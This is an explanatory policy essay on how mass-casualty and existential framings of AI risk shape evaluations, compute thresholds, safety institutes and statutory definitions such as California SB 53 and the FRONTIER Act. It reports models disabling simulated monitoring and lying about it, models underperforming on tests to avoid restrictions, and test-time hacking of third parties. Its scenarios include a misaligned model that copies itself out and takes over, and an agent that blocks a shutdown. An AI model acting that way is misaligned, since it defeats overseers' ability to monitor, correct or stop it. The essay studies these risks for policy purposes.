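# Mass-casualty and extinction scenarios in AI policy: how the choice of framing changes tests, thresholds and institutions

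## Background: frontier models, the disasters feared from them, and the bodies that test them

Governments that make policy on advanced artificial intelligence have two kinds of disaster in mind. In a mass-casualty scenario, an event such as an epidemic started with an AI model's help kills dozens to many millions of people but leaves humanity able to recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. People who worry about existential catastrophe from AI often picture a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will. A takeover could happen with or without mass death.

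Both fears concern the same small group of very capable models, and mostly the same government offices test those models for both. So it isn't obvious how much it matters which disaster a government has in mind.

### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. General-purpose models do many unrelated jobs (write software, summarise a legal file, suggest why a laboratory experiment failed), where older AI programs typically did one. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) refers to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". By that definition, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because competitors release better ones. Statutes need a more fixed definition, and each sets its own test.

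*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, explains how developers build these models. Each model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Post-training refines the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. The developer then adds other software around the model. Some of it filters out dangerous requests, and some, such as a web browser and a memory, turns the model into an agent, which can carry out a long task with little supervision.

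Developers don't write a model's skills in by hand and can't fully predict which skills training will produce, so they test the model to find out. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights and enough hardware can run it. Once a developer publishes the weights, as some do, nobody can recall them.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. A rough estimate takes four numbers:

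training compute ≈ chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

A training run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), would use about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. These are round, illustrative figures, but the scale is realistic. Bengio and colleagues describe pre-training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

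A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, with compute serving as a stand-in for capability. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. But it has become a worse guide to capability. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains came increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer, and the training total doesn't include computation during use. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on much of the skill at a fraction of the cost.

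### Evaluations and uplift

An evaluation is a structured test of a model or of the system around it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) calls for testing both "abilities and tendencies", which require different experiments. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In one cited by Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, researchers have given models a goal in a simulated workplace, told them to reach it "at all costs", and watched whether they switched off the simulated monitoring. Some models did, and then made false statements about it when asked. The instruction makes the result weaker evidence about ordinary use, but the result does show that some models can behave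 this way.

Neither sort of test is fully dependable. Test scores often overstate how useful a model is in practice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Scores can also be too low. Models increasingly recognise when they may be under test, which is called evaluation awareness, and in some experiments models scored worse on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. The British founding paper acknowledged the limits of testing and said that the institute would not designate any system "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release one.

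Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI system than with the other resources available. To measure it, researchers split volunteers into two groups, give both access to the internet but only one access to the AI system, and compare results. If 5 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 15 of 100 succeed with the internet and the model, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a tripling of the success rate. Which figure is more alarming depends on how many people would try. Because uplift is measured against a baseline, a model that merely repeats what a search engine finds may score well on a knowledge test and still provide no uplift.

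Researchers can't directly test how much AI helps people make biological weapons, because doing so might breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so they use harmless stand-in tasks such as growing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues report mixed findings. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they had few participants, and newer models quickly made them obsolete. A more recent study found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially with stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. Measurement practice is still unsettled, and on 24 November 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the US executive branch has used since September 2026 to mean AI in general, not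 AI beyond human ability.

An uplift study estimates how much an AI system would help a person who wants to do harm, by comparing what people can do with and without it. Even a well-run study doesn't measure the danger of an AI system acting against everyone's wishes, because in that case there is no such person to help.

### Three scenarios

Imagine four people who have decided to cause an epidemic. They know some biology, but none has handled a dangerous pathogen. Without help they would probably stall, because written sources leave out much of what laboratory workers learn by doing. An AI model with weak safeguards answers their questions for months and helps them work out why each attempt failed. Eventually they release a contagious agent in a large city. By the time doctors identify the disease, travellers have carried it abroad. Several million people die before vaccines and quarantine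 end the outbreak. This scenario is an example of misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm.

How plausible the story is depends on what was holding the group back. Models already supply a good deal of the knowledge, but a chatbot helps much less with physical obstacles, which include getting equipment and controlled materials and carrying out difficult procedures without mistakes. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) relays a more recent warning from an international group of experts that biological misuse is coming to require less expertise as AI gets better at tasks such as pathogen design. Bengio and colleagues note that other experts think the physical obstacles are the main ones.

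In the cyberattack scenario, a hostile state's hackers direct a team of AI agents against the hospitals and electricity grid of one region in midwinter. The agents find weaknesses in many organisations at once, faster than the defenders can repair them. Hospitals lose their patient records and then their power, and neighbouring hospitals can't take the patients because they have been hit too. Perhaps hundreds of people die of cold or delayed treatment, or perhaps thousands if the outage lasts for weeks. Engineers then restore the systems and normal life resumes.

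Parts of this have already happened. In one competition an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and Bengio and colleagues found criminal and state-linked groups using general-purpose AI in their operations. In their evidence, which ended in December 2025, AI had mostly made existing attack methods faster or larger in scale. They left open whether attackers or defenders gain more, since defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws.

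In the last scenario, no person intends harm. A company trains a model to run much of its research and gives it wide access to the company's computers. Training leaves the model with a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended, and the tests don't reveal this. Once in use, the model copies itself to outside machines, earns money online and becomes indispensable to firms and government ministries. By the time the company notices the problem, too many people depend on the model, or disbelieve the warning, for a shutdown to work. From then on, the model makes the important decisions. People may or may not go on living in comfort, but no later generation can reverse the outcome.

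A simpler case shows how an AI system can learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, but nobody could have told the difference until the coin moved. A takeover would require much more. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions: AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them for that purpose, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree about whether these conditions will ever coincide. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others expect that AI systems will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

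In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, by which they meant cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Loss of control has already occurred in the broader sense of an AI system acting outside the control of its developer or user, at any scale of harm. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) recounts disclosures in summer 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked into third parties' systems during testing. These incidents fall far short of an AI system gaining lasting power over anyone, but they weaken the objection that AI systems escape control only in thought experiments.

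### How both fears entered policy

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The organisers kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and they wanted to open up discussion, according to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). A statement this short committed its signatories to no account of how extinction would come about and to no particular policy.

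Five months later, the British government brought together the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, at Bletchley Park. The declaration they agreed on 1 November 2023 is milder and does not use the word "extinction". It refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which could describe a bad epidemic or the end of humanity. It is more specific about causes, naming both intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Governments worried only about terrorists could therefore sign it alongside those worried about AI takeover. This breadth probably made agreement easier, though the drafters may not have chosen every word for that purpose.

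The first safety institutes date from the same weeks. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI, whatever its current name. Britain set one up "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its founding paper listed chemical weapons and cyberattacks among the dangers, and recorded some experts' concern that humanity could lose control of advanced systems, with "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". Calling the consequences permanent is an existential framing. The institute was not a regulator and depended on companies to share information voluntarily. The United States announced its own institute at the summit, as Privacy Laws & Business's *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023) reported.

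In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their testing bodies. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were all forms of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. But in a statement to Parliament the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves", as well as from malicious users. The institute still lists research on whether people can keep control of AI systems.

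In June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift towards the potential of commercial AI, with testing for safety and vulnerabilities to continue. The body has since changed its name to CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes national security evaluations focused on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Epidemics and power cuts easily fit that description, but whether an AI takeover does depends on what officials would accept as a demonstration.

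New names and mission statements are weak evidence of what a government does, since an office can rename itself and keep running the same tests. If a government that fears only mass-casualty scenarios would act differently from one that also fears existential catastrophe, the difference should be visible in the tests its institute runs, the models its laws cover, the powers its officials hold and the institutions it funds.

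## How many die and what causes it are separate questions

The cause of an AI disaster does not determine how many people it kills. A virus that terrorists engineer with a chatbot's help could kill everyone, and an AI system that escapes human control could kill a few dozen people before an engineer shuts it down. Public debate nonetheless tends to associate terrorism with an epidemic that kills many people and then ends, and loss of control with humanity losing its future.

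Official language also mixes the two questions. The 2023 extinction statement named an outcome but no cause. The British technology secretary justified the AI Security Institute's new name by citing a cause, misuse, without specifying the size of the disaster. The minister's examples don't settle whether the new name marks a retreat from extinction to smaller disasters.

The older literature treated the number of deaths and their cause as separate questions. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) listed ways in which intelligent life from Earth might suddenly die out, in rough order of probability. A "badly programmed superintelligence" (a machine far more intelligent than people, with the wrong goals) came fourth, and a virus engineered by a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" came fifth. He therefore treated loss of control and misuse as routes to the same outcome.

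### The grid

Crossing severity with cause gives eight combinations, and it isn't hard to think of an example for each.

| Severity | Misuse | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recoverable disaster | A small group uses a model to start an epidemic that kills several million people | An agent running a chemical plant blocks a shutdown command, and the leak kills 60 people |
| Collapse of civilisation | Attackers use AI to black out three continents, and the wars that follow destroy modern industry | Self-copying agents disable the networks that deliver food, power and money, and nobody can remove them |
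| Extinction | A tyrant uses AI to design a virus that spreads unnoticed and kills everyone | A system told to solve a mathematical problem turns all available matter into computing hardware |
| Permanent disempowerment | A ruling group uses AI to make its dictatorship impossible to overthrow | AI systems take over the important decisions, and people can never take them back |

Both extinction examples adapt Bostrom's. The dictatorship example comes from Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), and the blackout example comes from Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024).

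The rows are not ordered by number of deaths, since permanent disempowerment might kill nobody and a recoverable disaster could kill hundreds of millions. The first row differs from the others in whether humanity recovers its prospects. The "collapse" row could fall on either side of that division, because some collapses might be reversible.

The causes in the columns also overlap. If someone releases an AI agent with orders to spread and then can't stop it, misuse has turned into loss of control. Bostrom made a similar point about nuclear weapons, which states build on purpose but which then create a risk of accidental war.

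### Four definitions

*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three standard definitions. Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised this to a risk that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as one that threatens such destruction.

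The fourth definition is for a different term, "global catastrophic risk". Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used it loosely for risks that might "inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They ruled out an event with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, and counted one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage even if it spared some region. They deliberately left the threshold between those figures vague.

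Definitions of "global catastrophic risk" differ most clearly on permanence. Bostrom and Cirkovic didn't require it, so both a bad influenza pandemic and human extinction meet their definition. Other writers use the term only for recoverable catastrophes. *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry on the same forum, classes a worldwide collapse as existential only if it is irreversible, and otherwise as a global catastrophe. Two people can therefore disagree about whether extinction is a "global catastrophic risk" only because they define the term differently.

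Bostrom added the word "desirable" to his definition in 2013, and acknowledged that the concept is partly evaluative. If a stable world government permanently blocked further technological progress, humanity might live on comfortably, but Bostrom would still count the result as an existential catastrophe because the species would never reach what he calls technological maturity. That case fits less easily into Ord's three types, which are extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. The difference matters for AI policy because, by Bostrom's definition, a permanent worldwide ban on advanced technology could be the kind of catastrophe its supporters wanted to prevent.

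Ord and Bostrom also differ about speed. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as taking a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". Bostrom's 2002 paper includes "whimpers", in which a civilisation gradually but irrevocably loses what it values. But his whimpers begin only after humans have given way to a "posthuman" civilisation, so they don't describe present-day society slowly failing.

Ord and Bostrom differ less over whose future counts than their wording suggests. Ord wrote of humanity and Bostrom of Earth-originating intelligent life, but another forum post, *Are existential risks just about humanity*, points out that Ord's "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agent that people create. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, notes that writers more often use "existential risk" to mean extinction alone. This everyday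 usage is narrower than any of these definitions and leaves out the outcomes other than extinction that also worried Bostrom and Ord.

### An engineered pandemic that kills 90 per cent of people

An event that killed 90 percent of people alive today would leave roughly 800 million survivors, about as many people as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century. It would be the worst event in recorded history and a global catastrophe by any definition. Whether it was also an existential catastrophe would depend on what the survivors managed to do afterwards.

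Bostrom wrote in 2013 that one might expect an eventual recovery even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would not happen. He also doubted that civilisation would collapse and recover endlessly. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down civilisation every time, too weak to kill off the species, and able to recur whatever each new civilisation had learned from the last.

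On the other hand, Greaves lists as a possible existential catastrophe a pandemic that leaves people surviving at subsistence level, with advanced technology never returning. She offers this as a case that a good definition should cover, without arguing that it is likely. The collapse might be permanent because the pathogen persists in animals and keeps returning, or because the survivors later die out from something a larger population would have withstood. In 2002, Bostrom left open how well a human race living in stone-age conditions would resist extinction. These possibilities make permanent collapse hard to rule out, though neither seems enough to make it the default expectation.

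Greaves's work suggests a way to handle the uncertainty. She compares the expected value of the future lost in an event with the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would remove. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V if C happens] > α × (E[V] − E[V if humanity goes extinct now])

where E[V] is the expected value of the future and α is a "large fraction". She says 90 per cent would be a reasonable choice, and so would 50.

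Suppose the survivors have an 80 per cent chance of recovering fully, and that without recovery the future is worth almost nothing. Leaving aside the deaths, which on this accounting are small compared with the whole future, the pandemic removes about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. It isn't an existential catastrophe at either setting of α. If the chance of recovery is only 40 per cent, the loss is 60 per cent, and the pandemic qualifies at α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.9. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real one. But the death toll is the same in both cases, so it can't determine on its own which row of the grid the event belongs in.

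Greaves suggests that E[V if C happens] should measure what C would bring about and leave out anything C would merely reveal. She describes an AI-enabled dictatorship that is secretly impossible to overthrow. If the public discovered this, its expectations for the future would fall sharply, but the catastrophe would have happened earlier, when the dictators took over.

### A takeover in which nobody dies

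If AI systems permanently took over all the important decisions, against most people's wishes, but everyone still lived out a normal life, counting deaths would miss the change. Bostrom and Cirkovic did not require deaths for a global catastrophe, since they listed worldwide tyranny as a candidate, but they did require serious damage to well-being.

Whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe depends on what the AI systems do with their power. Bostrom's category of "flawed realisation" requires an outcome that is both dismal and irreparable. Greaves argues that, from an impartial point of view, even the replacement of humans by AI need not be a catastrophe if the successors are intelligent and sentient or create many beings with good lives. Many people would reject that view. A government also answers to its living citizens, who may object to losing control of their country even if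 the new rulers treat everyone well.

Other philosophers put self-government into the definition. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, reads Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne as counting any serious threat to living people's autonomy as an existential threat. On that reading, a takeover that leaves people comfortable qualifies. She objects that they left out futures in which people survive with very low well-being. The three authors concede the omission but doubt that it matters much. They argue that if competition for resources led AI systems to push people down to subsistence, it would probably push them below it too, and so to extinction. They call the model behind this argument naive, and it doesn't apply to a takeover in which people stay comfortable. They think definitions of "existential risk" should be judged by how useful they are for the purpose at hand.

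### A rogue agent that kills 60 people

The chemical-plant accident in the grid falls far below Bostrom and Cirkovic's floor, and nobody would call it existential, but some AI statutes set death counts low enough to cover it. Judged only by severity, it is a small industrial accident by historical standards.

The accident's cause might make it much more important, even though an official who sorts reports by number of deaths would put it near the bottom. If the agent misread a badly written instruction, investigators would learn little about other systems. If it understood the shutdown command, blocked it to protect its production target and misled the operators, investigators would have evidence of a disposition that could do far more damage in an agent with wider access. The same question about cause applies to the milder agent incidents of summer 2026.

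### Many small harms that together disable society

Kasirzadeh's paper is about harms that would not be considered existential individually. She contrasts the decisive hypothesis, that superintelligent AI could cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline through "abrupt large-scale events", with the accumulative hypothesis, that smaller disruptions could build up and weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

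In the accumulative process, different AI systems first disturb different parts of society, such as the economy, politics and the armed forces. The disturbances spread through the links between these parts and amplify one another, and society becomes less able to correct itself. Eventually, a shock that society would once have withstood causes it to collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have ruined public discussion, and governments watch everyone. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, distrustful governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The same attack might have been a recoverable disaster in a healthier society, so the severity of an event depends partly on the condition of the society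 it hits.

Vredenburgh compares the process to a financial crisis. For decades banks ran down their cash reserves, and because a bank in trouble could borrow from the others, no single failure pushed regulators to act. By the time the weakness was obvious, the whole system was fragile.

The main objection is that societies notice trouble and push back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He makes the same objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems outperform them, with no sudden takeover. In the past, people have organised against technologies they feared, and governments have changed course.

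This is a good objection to how smoothly the story unfolds, but it overstates the case against Kasirzadeh. She allows for temporary local recoveries, and in her account citizens do resist surveillance, but their resistance provokes more of it. Jedlička does not conclude that resistance would make things safe. He expects the future to branch, and thinks that conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself do some of the worst damage. He shows that a steady slide is only one of several possibilities.

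Permanence looks like the weaker part of Kasirzadeh's argument. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains why a collapse might reach everywhere and leave no unharmed region to help the others, but not why nobody would ever rebuild. Her scenario therefore supports a claim about accumulative catastrophe better than one about accumulative existential catastrophe, and she allows for this weaker reading herself.

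Speed is a separate question from severity and cause. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a sudden nuclear war could leave survivors in misery, while AI systems could gather power slowly before causing extinction. Accumulative harm also fits neither column of the grid well, since much of it comes from companies and governments using AI as intended. The vocabulary is still unsettled. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative" for harms from repeated everyday use and treats them as a separate type of risk from existential ones.

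### Which disputes turn on severity and which on cause

Disputes about what to test, and when, are mostly about the cause of harm. An uplift study is the right test for misuse whether the feared epidemic would kill a thousand people or everyone. For loss of control, testers need to know whether a system obeys a shutdown command, in the case of the chemical plant as much as in a takeover. The cause also affects when to test, because outsiders can misuse a model only after it is released or stolen, while a developer can lose control of a model it uses only internally.

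Whether governments can safely wait for evidence depends on how severe a disaster could be. Bostrom observed in 2002 that people learned to manage familiar dangers by trial and error, which fails when they cannot recover from the first error. After a recoverable disaster, legislators can tighten the rules, courts can award damages and engineers can study what went wrong. How much a society should spend on recovery also depends on severity, since food stocks and spare transformers help only if people survive. Severity is also central to the argument over how small a probability justifies an expensive precaution.

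Some disputes depend on both how many people could die and what would kill them. Someone who wants to halt frontier development has to show that the possible loss is large enough to justify a halt and that the danger comes from new models rather than from misuse of existing ones. A halt to new models might do little about accumulative harm, because the damage comes from widespread use. For that kind of harm, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, alongside centralised international control, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, for decisive harm. Vredenburgh points out that when AI decisions are judged one at a time, each new deployment may add too little risk to justify caution, even when the combined risk would justify it.

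## How laws define an AI catastrophe

Most American laws on frontier models define a catastrophe by setting a minimum amount of harm and listing the ways a model must have contributed to it. California enacted the first law of this kind, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines which risks these developers must assess.

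The statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

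- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The casualty threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so an attack that maims 51 people and kills nobody meets it. The definition describes a risk, so a developer has to apply it before anything has happened.

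### The other definitions

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's casualty test for "critical harm" was "mass casualties", which it did not define. Damage of $500 million would also have qualified if it came from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed under limited human oversight. The definition also covered other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity. Vague wording is riskier for developers when a court can impose penalties based on it, and SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general sue them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less. SB 53 imposed lighter duties than SB 1047 and made the definition clearer by replacing "mass casualties" with a number.

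The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also used "critical harm", with a minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Later amendments brought it into line with California's law. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. By October all three states had enacted their laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's June 2026 comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, treats the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk as a common model.

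The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would write nearly the same definition into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with four cosponsors. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office gives the minimum as "50+" deaths or serious injuries, but the July text requires "more than 50", as California's law does. Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the new version leaves stronger state laws in force, whereas the July bill would have displaced much of what the three states had enacted. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill.

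The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without setting a minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on a model. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, give examples that include chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and the spread of false or discriminatory content. None of the American AI definitions covers anything like the spread of such content.

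The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is the only one of these texts that names existential risk. It defines the term as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This is narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's definition because it leaves out permanent collapse and permanent dictatorship. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm human civilisation, or set it back, on a global scale. It requires federal agencies to assess hazards including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and emerging technologies, and to plan for keeping people alive afterwards. It places no duties on AI developers.

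| Text | Status in December 2026 | Term | Minimum deaths or serious injuries | Minimum damage | Single incident? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million, for some causes | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act (amended) and Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California | Yes |
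| FRONTIER Act, July text | Since revised, not law | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| EU AI Act | In force | Systemic risk | None | None | No |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | In force | Global catastrophic risk; existential risk | Harm to civilisation worldwide; extinction | None | No |

### One incident or several

None of the American AI definitions specifies where one incident ends and the next begins. Suppose the same group releases a toxin in three cities over a month and kills 30 people each time. The 90 deaths are well over California's minimum if the releases count as one incident, but each release falls well short if they count as three.

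Courts have found it hard to decide whether harm came from one event or several. After 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought for years over whether the two aircraft strikes counted as one "occurrence" or two, and juries reached different answers for different policies. The definitions in that dispute at least came from contracts that lawyers had negotiated to count losses.

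MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recorded that an earlier draft of SB 53 covered linked attacks by counting harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The draft set the minimum at more than 100 people, so the three toxin attacks would have counted as a single scheme but still fallen 11 casualties short, unless enough survivors had serious injuries. The final law halved the number and dropped "scheme, or course of conduct", which made it stricter about one large attack but not about a campaign of smaller ones.

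Obernolte and Trahan's federal discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, had no single-incident rule, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out. Under that wording, the 90 deaths could have been added together. The bill they introduced seven weeks later restored the rule.

The single-event rule is defensible. A model with hundreds of millions of users will have some connection to many unrelated deaths, and without a limit a developer might have to add them all up. A single event is also much easier to investigate. But the rule excludes Kasirzadeh's accumulative harm. The wording "scheme, or course of conduct" would not cover it either, since the many small disruptions in Kasirzadeh's account have no common plan behind them.

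The rule probably matters less before a model's release than after an attack. A model that can help a group kill 30 people in each of three attacks can very likely help it kill 60 in one, so a developer assessing the model before release should find a catastrophic risk either way. After the attacks, the developer has to decide whether the law requires a report, and the number of deaths in each city matters.

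### Which causes count

All the American AI definitions in the table limit the causes as well as the harm, though SB 1047's catch-all made its limits loose. The lists in SB 53 and FRONTIER include both misuse and loss of control, so they cover fears about terrorists as well as fears about the models themselves. Neither list includes ordinary malfunction.

Suppose hospitals across a state use a frontier model to calculate drug doses, and an error kills 200 patients before anyone notices. The deaths probably fall outside the definition, even though there are four times as many as the law requires, because the model did not attack computers, evade anyone's control or help anyone build a weapon, and an unintended error is not murder or assault. The chemical-plant agent that blocks a shutdown command and causes 60 deaths falls inside the definition because it evaded its user's control. Those deaths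 would probably not count if the agent had merely misread an instruction.

This is a defensible place to draw the line. Product liability and medical regulation already deal with faulty tools, and a model that resists shutdown, unlike a dosing error, is a sign of worse to come. But "catastrophic risk" in these laws covers only certain kinds of disaster, rather than any disaster above a certain size, and those kinds are all that the laws require developers to look for.

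Small differences in the lists also affect which attacks count. California counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a hostile state chose the targets and supervised AI agents attacking hospitals and power stations, the attack might kill hundreds of people without meeting that condition. FRONTIER's July text keeps the condition for autonomous attacks but adds "cyber weapon" to the weapons that a model must not help people develop or release, which covers most of the attacks that California's condition excludes.

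The two texts also describe a model's help with weapons differently. California requires "expert-level assistance", while FRONTIER requires assistance "that is not publicly available". FRONTIER's phrase is closer to uplift, since it compares the model's help with what a person could find anyway. Both texts exclude information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the statutory term for a broadly trained general-purpose model). A developer therefore can't defend a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

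Both texts exempt lawful activity of the federal government. The exemption keeps military and intelligence work out of a law about private companies. It also means the definition would not apply if the federal government lawfully used AI to make its own rule impossible to overthrow.

### Loss of control when nobody is hurt

The definition of catastrophic risk lists "evading control" as a cause, but it also requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Whether an escape that causes no harm has any legal significance depends on a separate term, "critical safety incident", which determines what developers must report.

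California and FRONTIER each list four kinds of critical safety incident, and the lists look alike:

| Incident | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (removal) | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Counts without harm |
| A catastrophic risk that has come true | Counts | Counts |
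| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Counts without harm |
| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Counts without harm, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The same |

The entry on deception shows that California's drafters accepted one kind of warning sign that involves no actual harm, provided it meets a condition about risk. Both texts exclude deception that a test was designed to elicit. By contrast, Future of Privacy Forum found that the June federal draft required no actual harm for a critical safety incident but omitted deception. The July bill kept the June draft's approach to harm and added the deception entry from the states.

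FRONTIER's definitions do not explain what "loss of control" means. Bengio and colleagues use a narrow definition that leaves out any escape that is easily reversed, and under it developers might never file a report. If the term instead covers any agent that leaves the sealed computer environment where its developer is testing it, developers might file reports every month. The bill's exclusion for tests applies only to deception, so it doesn't settle whether an escape during testing counts as loss of control.

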